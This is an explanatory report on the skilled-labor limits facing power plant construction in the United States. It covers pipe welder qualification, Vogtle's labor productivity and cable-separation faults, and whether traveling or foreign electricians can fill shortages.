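Welding pipe in a power plant is harder than welding in a factory, where the welder can often clamp a part to a table and turn it so that the molten metal lies flat in the joint. The plant's pipe is already in place, so the welder has to work around it, overhead at the bottom and vertically up the sides, sometimes with another pipe a few inches away. The welder can usually reach only the outside, but the first pass, called the root, must fuse the inner edges completely. A small gap might never matter in a trailer frame, but in a steam pipe, pressure and temperature swings can start a crack at any gap, and a burst can kill people.

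Before anyone welds the real pipe, engineers write a welding procedure that specifies the filler metal, electric current, temperatures and order of the passes. They use it to make a sample joint, and a laboratory pulls and bends pieces of the joint to check that the procedure works.

Welders then take a test to show they can follow the welding procedure. A common test uses a short pipe fixed at 45 degrees, which forces the welder to work at every angle. Examiners either X-ray the finished joint or cut strips from it and bend them into a U to see whether the weld opens up.

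Passing a qualification test qualifies a welder only for a certain range of work. PHMSA's *Part 192 Welding Regulations* (2021), training slides from the federal pipeline safety regulator, describes a broad qualification that takes two welds. In one, the welder joins two pipes end to end, and in the other, cuts a hole in a horizontal pipe and attaches a second pipe hanging straight down from it. A welder who passes both on pipe 12.75 inches across qualifies for every diameter. But a change in the welding process, the class of filler metal or the direction of welding requires a new test.

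Pipeline welders commonly work from the top of the pipe down, which is fast, while power plant welders usually work upward, which suits thick walls. An experienced pipeline welder may therefore need practice and another test before welding steam pipe.

Qualifications also lapse without practice. Under Section IX of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, a qualification generally lasts six months. *Validity Of Welder Qualification*, an article on a specialist website, calls the renewal terms "very liberal" because a welder only has to use the same process under the employer's supervision within that time. TWI, a British welding institute, notes that the European standard also requires revalidation every two years. American rules for oil and other liquid pipelines are stricter than Section IX. According to eCFR's *§ 195.222 Welders and welding operators*, a welder must have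 used the process and had a weld tested and accepted within the past six months.

A welder who has spent a year supervising a crew has to requalify before welding pipe again. This should take days rather than years if the welder still has the skill.

### Codes for power plants, pipelines and reactors

Welders can move between power plants, refineries and gas export terminals without learning a new system. Steam pipe in a power plant generally falls under ASME's power piping code, B31.1, while refineries and export terminals mostly use B31.3, but both codes rely on ASME's Section IX for testing welders. A new employer generally has to test a welder again, although unions and contractors can save time by having several employers witness one test.

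Cross-country pipelines usually follow Standard 1104 of the American Petroleum Institute, though federal rules also accept Section IX. How often a gas pipeline welder must pass a test depends on the hoop stress, which is the stress around the pipe wall caused by the pressure inside:

hoop stress = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × wall thickness)

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), welders generally need a successful weld test within the past six months to work on gas pipe whose hoop stress is at least 20 percent of the level at which the steel begins to stretch permanently. A 24-inch pipe with a half-inch wall and gas at 1,000 pounds per square inch has a hoop stress of 24,000 pounds per square inch, which is 46 percent of that level if its steel begins to stretch permanently at 52,000. Welders with the more basic qualification for low-stress pipe can instead requalify once a year, according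 to FindLaw's *§ 49.192.229 Limitations on welders and welding operators*.

Builders of nuclear components follow Section III of the ASME code. Welders still take Section IX tests, but the builder also has to trace pipe and filler metal back to their makers, record who made each weld, and stop work at set points for inspection. A good steam-pipe welder can make these welds, but the extra steps add hours to each joint.

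### Welding one steam pipe

The main steam pipes in a combined-cycle plant are often made of Grade 91, a steel with about 9 percent chromium. It stays strong at more than 1,000°F, but only if crews control its temperature carefully while they weld it. The hours below are estimates for joining two lengths of pipe 16 inches across, with walls an inch and a half thick, not measurements from a particular plant.

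Pipefitters line up the ends and fill the pipe with argon, which keeps air from damaging the hot metal inside. Technicians wrap the joint in electric heaters and bring it to about 400°F. Preheating drives off moisture and slows the cooling of the weld, which makes cracks less likely. Two welders, working on opposite sides of the pipe, then make the root pass and fill the groove layer by layer. They clean each layer before adding the next and keep the steel below about 600°F between passes.

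The groove takes roughly 20 pounds of weld metal. If a welder deposits two pounds an hour while the arc is burning, and it burns for a quarter of the working day, the joint takes 20 ÷ 2 ÷ 0.25 = 40 hours of labor, or 20 hours for each of the two welders.

The joint then has to cool to about 200°F so that the steel finishes hardening, which leaves it brittle. Technicians reheat it to around 1,375°F, hold it there for about two hours and cool it slowly, which takes most of a day. If they don't heat it enough, the weld stays brittle, and if they overheat it, the steel loses strength. Neither mistake is visible from outside, so inspectors measure the hardness.

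Inspectors also X-ray the joint or test it with ultrasound. X-rays show gas pockets and trapped slag well, but everyone else has to leave the area because of the radiation. Ultrasound is usually better at finding flat cracks and doesn't interrupt nearby work. With fitting, heating and inspection, the joint might take 70 hours of labor over five days.

Suppose that 100 joints take 4,000 hours to weld and each repair takes another 20 hours. If inspectors reject 3 percent of the joints on a good job and 10 percent on a bad one, repairs would add 60 hours to the good job and 200 to the bad one. The 200 hours are only 5 percent more welding, but crews must also repeat the preheating, heat treatment and inspection for each repair, so one bad joint could hold up the steam system for several days.

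### Does the country lack 320,500 welders?

The American Welding Society, the industry's professional body, publishes the best-known estimate of a welder shortage. Its *Shining a light on the welding workforce* projected that the United States would need 330,000 new welding professionals by 2028, and its *Where Are the Welders?* (2025) updated this to 320,500 by 2029. Polanin (2026), in *The Importance of Professional Development for Welding Instructors*, repeated the newer number.

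Like the claim about 81,000 missing electricians, the 330,000 estimate is mostly ordinary turnover. The figure, from the American Welding Society's *Shining a light on the welding workforce*, includes current openings, growth, and the replacement of people who retire, are promoted or change industry. It also covers six occupations with 771,000 workers in total, far more than the government counts as welders. The table compares it with projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Welders, Cutters, Solderers, and Brazers* and *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, and from O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends*, which also includes newer national figures.

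| Group | Workers | Openings per year | Openings as a share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding professionals, American Welding Society, 2024 | 771,000 | 82,500 | 10.7% |
| Welders, Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024 | 457,300 | 45,600 | 10.0% |
| Welders, O*NET OnLine, 2025 | 437,700 | 40,300 | 9.2% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters, Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024 | 504,500 | 44,000 | 8.7% |

The society's rate is only slightly higher than the government's. The government expects the number of welders to grow by 10,400 between 2025 and 2035, so nearly all the openings are to replace welders who leave.

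An older estimate, in the American Welding Society's *New AWS Welding Workforce Data Website Shines a Light*, put the number of welding professionals at 750,000 in 2021 and the need for new ones at 314,000 by 2024. The society's count later rose to 771,000. It should have fallen sharply if employers had failed to find the new welders they needed.

Pay doesn't point to a severe national shortage either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median annual pay for welders rose 4.2 percent, from $48,940 in May 2023 to $51,000 in May 2024. The median for plumbers and pipefitters rose 2.3 percent.

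### How many can weld high-pressure pipe

There is no official count of people qualified to weld high-pressure pipe, but pay and industry figures allow a rough estimate. Utility construction firms, which build pipelines, power lines and power plants, employed 11,690 welders in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their median welder earned $36.76 an hour, while only a tenth of all American welders earned more than $35.08. Pay that high suggests many of them do difficult pipe work. Adding the welders at power companies, gas distributors, gas pipelines and refineries brings the total to about 14,500, or 3 percent of all welders.

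That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the self-employed and industrial contractors classified elsewhere. The best-paid tenth of welders, about 42,000 people, is a generous upper estimate, because it includes some who build ships or aircraft.

The count should also include pipefitters who weld. Building equipment contractors employed 318,630 plumbers and pipefitters in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of them install plumbing, heating and cooling in buildings. If 5 to 10 percent can weld high-pressure pipe, they would add 16,000 to 32,000 people and bring the total to roughly 30,000 to 74,000.

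A gas plant that takes 4 hours of field labor per kilowatt, 22 percent of it by pipefitters, needs about 0.9 pipefitter hours per kilowatt. Finishing 20 GW of these plants a year would therefore take about 8,800 pipefitters. That is a fast pace, which would use about 30 percent of the turbines the world's factories can make. Many of the pipefitters would be measuring pipe and hanging supports rather than welding, so the national pool looks large enough unless other industries need most of it.

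Reactors would need more of the available workers. If construction takes 15.1 labor hours per kilowatt, the 1979 figure, and pipefitters do the same share of the work, finishing 10 GW of nuclear plants a year would require about 16,600 pipefitters.

The supply of pipe welders could also grow faster than the supply of electricians, because many people already know how to weld. If 5 percent of the welders in manufacturing learned to weld high-pressure pipe, that would add about 14,000 pipe welders, more than the total number of welders utility construction employed in 2023. Pay would give them a good reason to switch, since the median welder in utility construction earned 56 percent more than the median for all welders. But many wouldn't want to live in hotels and look for new work after each project, and others would fail the pipe-welding test.

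Boilermakers could fill some gaps because their core training is similar to that of pipefitters and welders, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But gas plants need boilermakers too, and utility construction firms employed only 2,280 of them in May 2023.

### Competition on the Gulf Coast

A gas export terminal cools natural gas to about −260°F to liquefy it for shipping. Building one involves welding miles of pipe, much of it stainless steel. In 2025, developers committed to several such projects in Louisiana and Texas, including Louisiana LNG, CP2 and the second phase of Port Arthur LNG. Terminals take years to build, so they will compete for pipe crews with gas plants planned for later this decade.

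In *Solving the Power Industry’s Labor Constraint*, a 2026 Power Magazine commentary, Steve Carter of the contractor S&B writes that power, petrochemical, export terminal and pipeline projects compete for the same specialized workers, many of them on the Gulf Coast. Carter should know, since S&B builds gas plants, but he is also promoting the company's practice of employing craft workers directly, and he doesn't say how many projects ran short of workers. Bechtel's projected shortfall of Gulf Coast craft workers is more specific, but it covers every trade, and Bechtel builds export terminals.

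A single project can require a large share of the welders in its area. The Beaumont–Port Arthur area had 1,860 welders of all kinds in May 2023. If a terminal employed 5,000 craft workers at its peak and a tenth of them were welders, it would need 500, more than a quarter of the area's total. Even before the 2025 projects, welders there averaged $30.07 an hour, 19 percent above the national average, and those in Baton Rouge averaged $33.89. O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends* gives projected growth of 11 percent in the state's welder jobs between 2022 and 2032, compared with 2 percent nationally over a similar period.

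Refineries also compete for workers when they shut down for maintenance. They hire pipefitters, welders and boilermakers for a few weeks of long shifts, and the overtime pay can draw workers away from power plant jobs. Pipeline builders need experienced welders too, though machines can make many of the joints on long lines.

Data centers compete more for pipefitters than for steam-pipe welders. Cooling water in a data center is at much lower pressure than steam in a power plant, and crews can join some of the pipe with mechanical couplings instead of welding it. But newer systems that bring liquid directly to AI chips often use stainless steel pipe, which has to be very clean inside. Welding it takes some of the same skills as making the root pass on a steam pipe.

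The Gulf Coast will probably be the hardest place to staff a gas plant while its export terminals are under construction. When a terminal is finished, nearby power projects can hire its crews, just as Pennsylvania's gas plants hired crews when shale drilling slowed.

### Power sources that need few pipe welders

Solar farms and batteries need almost no high-pressure pipe. Wind turbines need little field welding because factories weld the tower sections and crews bolt them together.

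Even a gas plant can avoid most of this work. A simple-cycle plant has gas turbines but no steam system, so it has no main steam pipe to weld. It burns about 50% more fuel for the same electricity, but a data center owner in a hurry might accept that and add the steam system later if there is room.

A shortage of pipe welders would therefore limit combined-cycle and nuclear construction more than it would limit the total power a country could add. In a takeoff, developers who couldn't find pipe welders could turn to solar, batteries and simple-cycle plants. They would still need electricians for all of these, and pipefitters to install the data centers' cooling.

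## What does Vogtle show about labor productivity?

The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle, in Georgia, opened seven years late and cost about twice what their owners had planned. Building them took far more labor hours than the builders expected. Much of the wasted time came from how managers used their workers rather than from a shortage of workers.

### Seven years late

Georgia Power led the project to build Vogtle Units 3 and 4 and owns 45.7 percent of them. In 2008, Georgia Power and its co-owners hired a group led by the reactor company Westinghouse to build the two 1,102 MW reactors for an essentially fixed price. Crews began pouring concrete for the first reactor in 2013. By 2015, the contractor had moved the opening dates to June 2019 and June 2020, according to ENR's *Construction Delays Stressing Vogtle Project's Economics*.

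Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over the project, and Bechtel became the construction contractor. In January 2018 the Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electricity prices, let the work continue with a new budget and schedule. The commission's staff hired engineers to monitor progress, and most of the figures below come from their final report, the Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023).

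| | Unit 3 opens | Unit 4 opens | Cost before financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in 2008 | April 2016 | April 2017 | About $10 billion |
| Plan in January 2018 | November 2021 | November 2022 | $17.1 billion |
| Outcome | July 2023 | April 2024 | About $21 billion |

With financing, the total came to more than $30 billion. At its busiest, the site had roughly 9,000 workers, including engineers and managers.

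### Hours spent and hours earned

Managers at Vogtle measured productivity with a cost performance index:

cost performance index = hours spent ÷ hours earned

Hours earned are the hours the plan allows for the work a crew has finished. If the plan allows 100 hours for a run of cable tray and the crew takes 150, the index is 1.5. A higher number is worse. (Many other projects divide the other way round, so that a higher number is better.)

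The Unit 3 figures in the next table come from *Direct Testimony of Don Grace* (2019), by the monitoring team's vice president of engineering.

| Month in 2019 | Hours spent | Hours earned | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 307,326 | 179,575 | 1.71 |
| May | 308,049 | 248,165 | 1.24 |
| June | 440,636 | 284,137 | 1.55 |
| July | 351,863 | 220,507 | 1.60 |
| August | 421,062 | 285,959 | 1.47 |
| September | 470,311 | 288,109 | 1.63 |
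| Total | 2,299,247 | 1,506,452 | 1.53 |

Crews spent about 793,000 more hours than the plan allowed for the work they finished, roughly what 800 people would work full time in six months. They put in 13 percent more hours than the plan allowed for everything scheduled in those months but finished only 74 percent of it, so a lack of workers doesn't explain the overrun.

The index kept getting worse. *Direct Testimony of Don Grace* (Grace, 2020) reports that the cumulative index, which counts all work since October 2017, rose between April 2019 and March 2020 from 1.21 to 1.35 for Unit 3 and from 1.26 to 1.32 for Unit 4. The cumulative index changes slowly because it includes so much earlier work. The weekly index averaged 1.51 for Unit 3 and 1.41 for Unit 4 from June 2019 to mid-March 2020.

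Electrical work on Unit 3 did much worse, with weekly averages of 3.87 for pulling cable and 6.49 for terminations. But a simple average of weekly ratios exaggerates the problem. If electricians spend 100 hours and earn 100 one week, then spend 100 and earn 10 the next, the weekly ratios are 1 and 10, which average 5.5. Over both weeks, they have spent 200 hours and earned 110, a ratio of 1.8.

The index also depends on the planned rates of work, which Grace argued were faster than Vogtle's crews had been able to achieve for most types of work. Georgia Power replied that it kept the rates set when Bechtel took over so that managers could compare one period with another, and that it allowed for the expected overrun separately. An index of 1.5 therefore doesn't mean that crews worked at two thirds of a normal pace. The index's rise over time is better evidence of falling productivity, although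 some of the rise may reflect harder work in more crowded rooms near the end of the job.

Vogtle probably took far more labor than the 1979 forecast of 15.1 hours per kilowatt for nuclear plants. Over the six months in the table, crews spent 2.1 hours per kilowatt on Unit 3. A year at that pace would use about as much labor per kilowatt as building an entire gas plant. If the site averaged 4,000 craft workers over eleven years, each working 2,000 hours a year, the two units took 88 million hours, or 40 hours per kilowatt. At that rate, finishing 10 GW of reactors a year would take 200,000 workers, as many as finishing 100 GW of gas plants a year at 4 hours per kilowatt.

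### What slowed the crews down

Unfinished design was one cause. In 2017 Georgia Power, relying on information from Westinghouse, reported that the design was about 95 percent complete. Much of what remained was wiring for lighting, communications and fire detection, which electricians were supposed to route on site and mark on the drawings. Space was tight because Westinghouse had originally designed the reactor's main buildings for a 600-MW plant. In one case Grace described, electricians had installed and connected the wiring and the equipment had power before anyone discovered that a planned pipe no longer fit. Engineers had to reroute the pipe.

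Factory-built modules were meant to reduce field labor, but the Louisiana factory that made many of them struggled to meet nuclear quality rules and delivered modules late and with defects. Georgia Power acknowledged that early modules needed redesign and rework. It also credited modules with shortening work on site, and used more of them in one of Unit 4's buildings.

Westinghouse's bankruptcy left gaps in quality and maintenance records. Some components had sat in warehouses or in the unfinished plant for years, possibly without proper maintenance. By early 2020 about 80 percent of component tests were failing, at least four times the rate Grace would have expected. He didn't know how many of these failures came from bad components rather than bad testing, but either would create more work.

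The owners also had trouble attracting and keeping electricians. On a 2021 earnings call, Southern Company executives said a growing economy had made this harder, and that more electricians had left than expected (MarketBeat's *Southern Q2 2021 Earnings Call Transcript* (2021)). This left Unit 4 short of workers. The company offered electricians better incentives, and staffing began to improve within weeks. This is good evidence of a shortage in 2021, but productivity was already poor in 2019.

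Vogtle Monitoring Group reported that absenteeism at the site was four times the industry standard, and the April 2019 schedule made no allowance for it. If the standard were 4 percent, for example, about one worker in six would be absent on a typical day. The rest of the crew might then have to wait or change tasks.

The pandemic made absenteeism worse. Georgia Power cut the workforce in April 2020 to slow the spread of the virus, and reported that the project lost key specialty workers. The company estimated that the pandemic used up three to four months of the schedule and cost $200 million. That figure appears to cover Georgia Power's share alone, which implies about $440 million for the whole project, only about a tenth of the $4 billion overrun after 2018.

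Southern Nuclear created more work by starting tests before crews had finished most of the construction. Electricians normally pull many cables along a route at once, but at Vogtle they sometimes pulled a single cable so that testers could try one component. When they came back to pull the rest, they often damaged the first cable or had to reopen seals and rework the trays. Testing in unfinished areas could also be dangerous. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that water entered a room during a test because a valve was open, and two electricians were hurt trying to get out.

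### Cables too close together

A nuclear plant has duplicate safety systems, so that if one fails, another can shut down and cool the reactor. Conduits and cable trays keep the systems' cables apart, because a single event such as a fire could otherwise disable both systems (Nuclear Regulatory Commission [NRC], 2021). The industry standard IEEE 384 sets the rules for this separation. Even lighting conduit can matter, since it could fall onto a safety cable in an earthquake.

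Southern Nuclear found cables too close together in late 2020, and the NRC began a special inspection in June 2021. Inspectors found that the company hadn't properly separated safety cables from others serving the reactor coolant pumps and equipment for shutting down the reactor, according to ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays*. They also found that it hadn't promptly identified and corrected the faults. In November the NRC (2021) finalized two findings and increased its oversight. Utility Dive (2021) reported that the faults would have kept Unit 3 from operating legally but posed no added risk to the public while the reactor had no fuel.

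To correct the faults, teams walked through the plant to check the cables, and crews redid work that broke the rules. Southern Nuclear expanded training for electrical work, increased inspections and took direct charge of quality control, which a contractor had been leading. It also extended the checks to Unit 4. Some of the repairs were poorly checked, and the NRC later found that the company had no process for ensuring that quality inspectors verified every separation fault inside a panel.

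The faults went unnoticed for so long partly because managers had counted work as complete before anyone inspected it. By March 2022, the number of unfinished electrical inspection reports had grown from roughly 20,000 to more than 25,000. One of the state's monitors estimated that this backlog delayed the reactors by several months and added around $500 million to the cost, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

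Before loading fuel, operators heat and pressurize a reactor's systems in a procedure called hot functional testing. American plants typically start loading fuel about six months after this testing begins, but Unit 3 took 18 months. The Vogtle Monitoring Group blamed electrical rework for much of the delay.

An electrician could pull and connect a cable well without knowing the separation rules. The Vogtle Monitoring Group concluded that engineers, supervisors and inspectors had also needed training in those rules before the work began. Hiring more electricians with ordinary commercial experience would therefore not have prevented the problem.

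### Did Unit 4 go better?

Unit 4 went from its first major pressure test to commercial operation in half the time Unit 3 took. Georgia Power supplied the figures below, except the one for Unit 4's last stage, which is calculated from the start of commercial operation on April 29, 2024.

| Stage | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of cold pressure test to start of hot testing | 191 days | 103 days |
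| Hot functional testing | 94 days | 42 days |
| End of hot testing to NRC approval to load fuel | 371 days | 88 days |
| Approval to start of fuel loading | 71 days | 20 days |
| Fuel loading to commercial operation | 291 days | 256 days |
| Total | 1,018 days | 509 days |

Some of this improvement came from better management. Crews finished more of Unit 4 before testing started, and testers needed senior managers' approval to take over part of an unfinished system. Southern Nuclear also checked Unit 4's spent fuel pool for leaks early, after a leak at Unit 3 had taken about seven months to repair.

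Halving the time doesn't mean Unit 4 took half the labor, because finishing more construction before testing moves some work earlier without eliminating it. In March 2020 the two units had almost the same cumulative productivity, 1.35 for Unit 3 and 1.32 for Unit 4, although the builders hadn't yet learned most of their lessons from Unit 3. Vogtle is therefore good evidence that managers can learn to organize the construction of a second reactor better, but weaker evidence that craft workers need fewer hours to build it.

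### Can the progress figures be trusted?

The progress reports were too optimistic. In April 2019 the project was officially 77 percent complete, but the owners had spent only 58 percent of the expected cost. Buying expensive equipment early would normally push spending ahead of progress. Between January 2021 and February 2022, the owners spent $2.6 billion, yet their estimate of the remaining cost rose by $0.2 billion. Reported completion rose from about 91 to 96 percent over roughly the same period.

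This probably makes the productivity index look too good as well. If crews earn hours for work that later fails inspection, the index doesn't reflect the failure until they redo the work.

Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Georgia Power wanted customers to pay for the reactors and the monitors worked for commission staff who represented the public. But the monitors took their figures for labor hours from the builders' own reports, and Georgia Power agreed that productivity had been a challenge from the beginning. The direction of the figures is therefore more trustworthy than their exact values.

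### Labor or management?

The Vogtle Monitoring Group attributed about $1.7 billion of the $4 billion overrun to delay and the other $2.3 billion to inefficient work. Delay was expensive because the owners had to keep paying managers and support staff, which cost roughly $100 million a month while both units were unfinished. The group calculated the $2.3 billion by subtracting the cost of delay from an earlier $2.8 billion cost increase. That figure includes rework and the effects of the pandemic, so it doesn't measure how slowly people worked.

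Between April 2019 and January 2023, the budget for finishing Vogtle, excluding contingency funds, grew by about $4.8 billion. Bechtel's construction work accounted for 43 percent of the increase, Southern Nuclear's own staff for 31 percent and subcontractors for 10 percent. The construction budget also covers Bechtel's supervisors and support staff, so craft labor was probably less than half of the increase.

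Craft workers also spent some of their paid time waiting. Managers wanted 13 weeks of work planned and ready to start, but never had more than three to six weeks' worth. They kept hiring anyway, and the Vogtle Monitoring Group reported thousands of idle hours.

Research on earlier reactors supports this. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs such as supervision caused more than half of the increase in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987. They also found that later plants of the same design tended to cost more than the first, and that labor productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

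Managers still had an understandable reason to accept some waste. A month of delay cost $100 million, as much as a million hours of craft labor at $100 an hour. The 793,000 extra hours on Unit 3 in mid-2019 would therefore have been worth paying for if they had brought both units' openings forward by a month. The monitors concluded that rushing delayed the openings instead. A data center owner in a takeoff would have similar reasons to crowd a site with workers, and could make the same mistake.

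A shortage of experienced people still mattered. When Westinghouse made its original estimates, companies were planning 14 AP1000 reactors, the model used at Vogtle, and the builders expected a qualified nuclear workforce to grow with them. The other projects stopped, so Vogtle had to train craft workers, supervisors and inspectors for a kind of work that had barely existed in the United States for 30 years. Management probably caused most of the waste, but more experienced supervisors and inspectors would likely have prevented some of it.

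### After Vogtle

When Unit 4 opened, nobody in the United States was building another large reactor, so the crews had no similar job to go to. The new units support 800 permanent jobs, according to Southern Company (2024), but running a reactor takes different skills from building one. Former Vogtle electricians and pipefitters can use their trades at factories and data centers, and welders can requalify fairly quickly. Reassembling the planners, supervisors and inspectors who had learned to work as a team would be harder.

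More reactors are planned. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to aim for ten large reactors under construction by 2030. That October, the government announced a partnership with Westinghouse and its owners to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors. The same month, the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper chose the investment firm Brookfield for talks on finishing two AP1000s at the V.C. Summer plant, where construction stopped in 2017.

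Ten reactors the size of Vogtle's, built over eight years at 40 labor hours per kilowatt, would need an average of about 28,000 craft workers. Even if all 9,000 people who worked at Vogtle at its peak came back, most of the workers would be new to building reactors.

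## Can workers from other states and countries fill the gap?

Traveling electricians often fill the gap at a particular site. But moving electricians within the United States doesn't increase the country's total number, and American law allows few foreigners in to do electrical construction.

### Electricians who travel

Union electricians find distant work through hiring halls. A contractor calls the IBEW local where the job is, and the local first offers the work to its own members on a list called Book 1. If too few accept, it offers the work to travelers, who are members of other locals listed on Book 2. Some contractors also keep their own traveling crews. EC&M's *The Rural Data Center Revolution* quotes an executive at Helix Electric whose national group moves together from one big project to the next.

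Workers travel mainly for the pay. Fortune (2025) reported that workers on the hiring platform Skillit average $39.33 an hour on data centers and $29.80 on other projects. Travelers often also get a living allowance, or per diem. Someone who receives $100 a day and shares a cheap rental can keep part of the allowance, often tax-free.

Housing is harder to find now that data center builders are moving into rural areas. EC&M cites a Pew analysis in which 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, but 67 percent of those planned or under construction are in rural areas. Some owners and contractors therefore build work camps. Mike Greenawalt, a former head of the electrical contractor Rosendin, was an apprentice at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona and recalled a camp about eight miles away. He thinks contractors should build more camps, because high pay and long overtime attract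 people but also burn them out. A camp that saves an hour's drive each way gives someone who works six days a week 12 more hours of rest each week.

### Moving a license to Texas

A traveler may also need a new license. Under a reciprocity agreement, one state accepts another's license without making the electrician start over. A 2025 Texas law required the state's licensing agency to seek more of these agreements, and since November of that year Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licenses, according to The Texas Tribune.

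Texas's new agreements with Iowa and Arkansas cover only master electricians, while the one with Alabama also covers journey-level workers, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Electricians News Articles*. Masters often run contracting firms, so the Iowa and Arkansas agreements probably help companies expand into Texas more than they add people to pull cable. But Texas has separate journey-level agreements with Iowa and Arkansas. The department's *Texas Expands Electrician Reciprocity with Ohio* (2026) lists ten states with journey-level agreements, including Oklahoma and New Mexico.

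Those ten states have about 24 million people, fewer than Texas. If their share of the country's electricians matches their share of its population, they have about 58,000. Persuading one in 20 of those electricians to move to Texas would bring it 2,900, roughly enough to wire one 1-GW data center campus in two years.

Texas doesn't seem to have published a count of licenses transferred under the new agreements. Cameron Dodd, an IBEW official in Austin, told The Texas Tribune that he expects the agreements to help but that it was too early to see their effects.

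### Why moving workers doesn't end a national shortage

Suppose Texas needs 1,000 more electricians, and 600 in Michigan are out of work. If all 600 move to Texas, the national shortage falls by 600. But if every electrician in Michigan has a job instead, each one who moves leaves a job to fill in Michigan, and the national shortage stays the same.

Michigan may now be close to that second case. Meitl (2026) writes in *Where Have All the Traveling Electricians Gone?* that Detroit's IBEW local has fewer than 100 of its 5,000 members on Book 1, and that other Midwestern halls can't fill all their calls. He was writing for a company that sells to contractors, and Detroit is only one city. Still, a list that short leaves few idle electricians to send elsewhere.

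Even before the current boom, a single project could use up the available travelers. IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge* describes the construction of the River Bend nuclear plant in Louisiana about 40 years ago. Hundreds of local members and travelers went to work there, and the union still had to let in nearly 1,000 nonunion electricians on temporary terms.

Customers wait longer when their electricians leave for higher-paying projects. A home builder in Abilene, where a data center pays electricians far more than local firms can, told The Texas Tribune that his houses now take two months longer to finish.

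### Visas for foreign workers

Immigration can increase the national supply, but no American visa is meant for large numbers of construction electricians. The table shows the main routes as of late 2026.

| Route | Who can use it | Yearly limit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-2B visa | Workers in temporary nonfarm jobs | 66,000, plus any extra visas the government allows | No new places for jobs starting before April 2027 |
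| H-1B visa | People in jobs that require a degree | 85,000 | Electricians don't qualify |
| B-1 visa or ESTA | Business visitors, including some equipment installers | None | No construction work or American pay |
| E-2 or L-1 visa | Certain employees of foreign investors or multinational companies | None | Too slow and costly for many short jobs |
| EB-3 green card | Skilled workers who settle permanently | About 40,000, including families | Often a wait of several years |

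The H-2B visa fits construction electricians best because it doesn't require a degree and allows stays of up to three years. But Financial Express' *US announces cap hit for temporary foreign worker visas* reports that employers used up the visas for the first half of fiscal year 2027 on September 4, 2026, almost a month before the year began. Most employers in the program are in hospitality, landscaping and seafood processing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-2B Work Visa Cap for Second Half of Fiscal Year* (2026).

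The government allowed up to 64,716 extra H-2B visas in fiscal 2026. It reserved at least 46,226 of them for people who had held H-2B status in the previous three years, according to the Federal Register, so few new electricians could have used those. The extra visas can also come late. Last winter's extra workers arrived only in February or March, according to Pabian Law's *H-2B Visa Cap Reached For First-half Of FY2027 (Winter-season)*.

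If electricians got all 66,000 regular H-2B places a year and each stayed for three years, the country would have 198,000 H-2B electricians at a time. That is fewer than the 225,000 to 350,000 electricians needed to wire new data centers if gas plant construction doubled the rate at which the country adds power. Hotels and landscapers would also have no H-2B workers.

Commissioning engineers can apply for an H-1B visa, but the places for fiscal 2027 ran out in March 2026. Employers must also generally pay a $100,000 fee to hire someone from abroad. Anderson (2026) reports in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* that the administration renewed the fee in September after a court had blocked it.

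The B-1 visa allows technicians to install, service or repair industrial equipment that an American buyer bought abroad. Under the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Business Visas (B-1) and Allowable Uses*, the sales contract must require the seller to do the work, the technician must have unique knowledge essential to it, and the technician's pay must come from outside the United States. People from countries in the visa waiver program can do the same work under ESTA, an online travel authorization for short visits.

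A Korean manufacturer could therefore send someone as a B-1 visitor to assemble and test a transformer it had sold to a utility. That person couldn't build the duct bank or pull cable across the site, because the B-1 rules exclude construction work. B-1 visitors may supervise or train construction workers, which might ease the shortage of supervisors. But where a state requires a licensed electrician to oversee apprentices, a visitor without a license wouldn't meet that requirement.

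### Why foreign training seldom counts

States accept one another's licenses when their requirements match. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's handout *Texas and Minnesota Reciprocity Highlights* supports a journey-level agreement by showing that both states require 8,000 hours of on-the-job training and a score of at least 70 on a state exam. Both also use the National Electrical Code.

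The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Transfer Your Out-of-State Electrician License to Texas* requires journey-level applicants to have passed the partner state's exam, held its license for a year and completed the supervised hours. Foreign electricians usually can't meet these conditions, however well trained they are, because they weren't licensed in a partner state. They may also struggle to prove to a licensing board that their supervision abroad was equivalent.

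Most countries supply homes at about 230 volts rather than 120, and their rules on wire sizes, colors and grounding differ from the American code. An experienced electrician from abroad could probably learn the differences in months. States could save these electricians years of repeated apprenticeship by giving credit for foreign experience to those who pass a practical test and a code exam.

Lineworkers face a lower barrier because they don't need a state license. Canadian crews already repair American lines after major storms, so their training evidently prepares them for work in the US.

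### The raid on the Hyundai-LG battery plant

On September 4, 2025, federal agents arrested 475 people, 317 of them South Korean, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. *Georgia Hyundai ICE Raid* (Kang, 2026) calls the raid the largest single-site immigration operation in the history of Homeland Security Investigations. Of the South Koreans, 170 had ESTA authorization and 146 had business or tourist visas, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Meeting of Korea-U.S. Visa Working Group*.

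Korean technicians at the plant had been coordinating the installation of battery-making machines and training American workers. Bynum (2025) reported that, according to immigration officials, the people they detained had expired visas or had entered under a visa waiver that barred them from working. The officials may have been wrong about some of them. PolitiFact cites an internal government document stating that one worker with a B-1 visa had not violated it, although the Department of Homeland Security insisted that he was not authorized to work.

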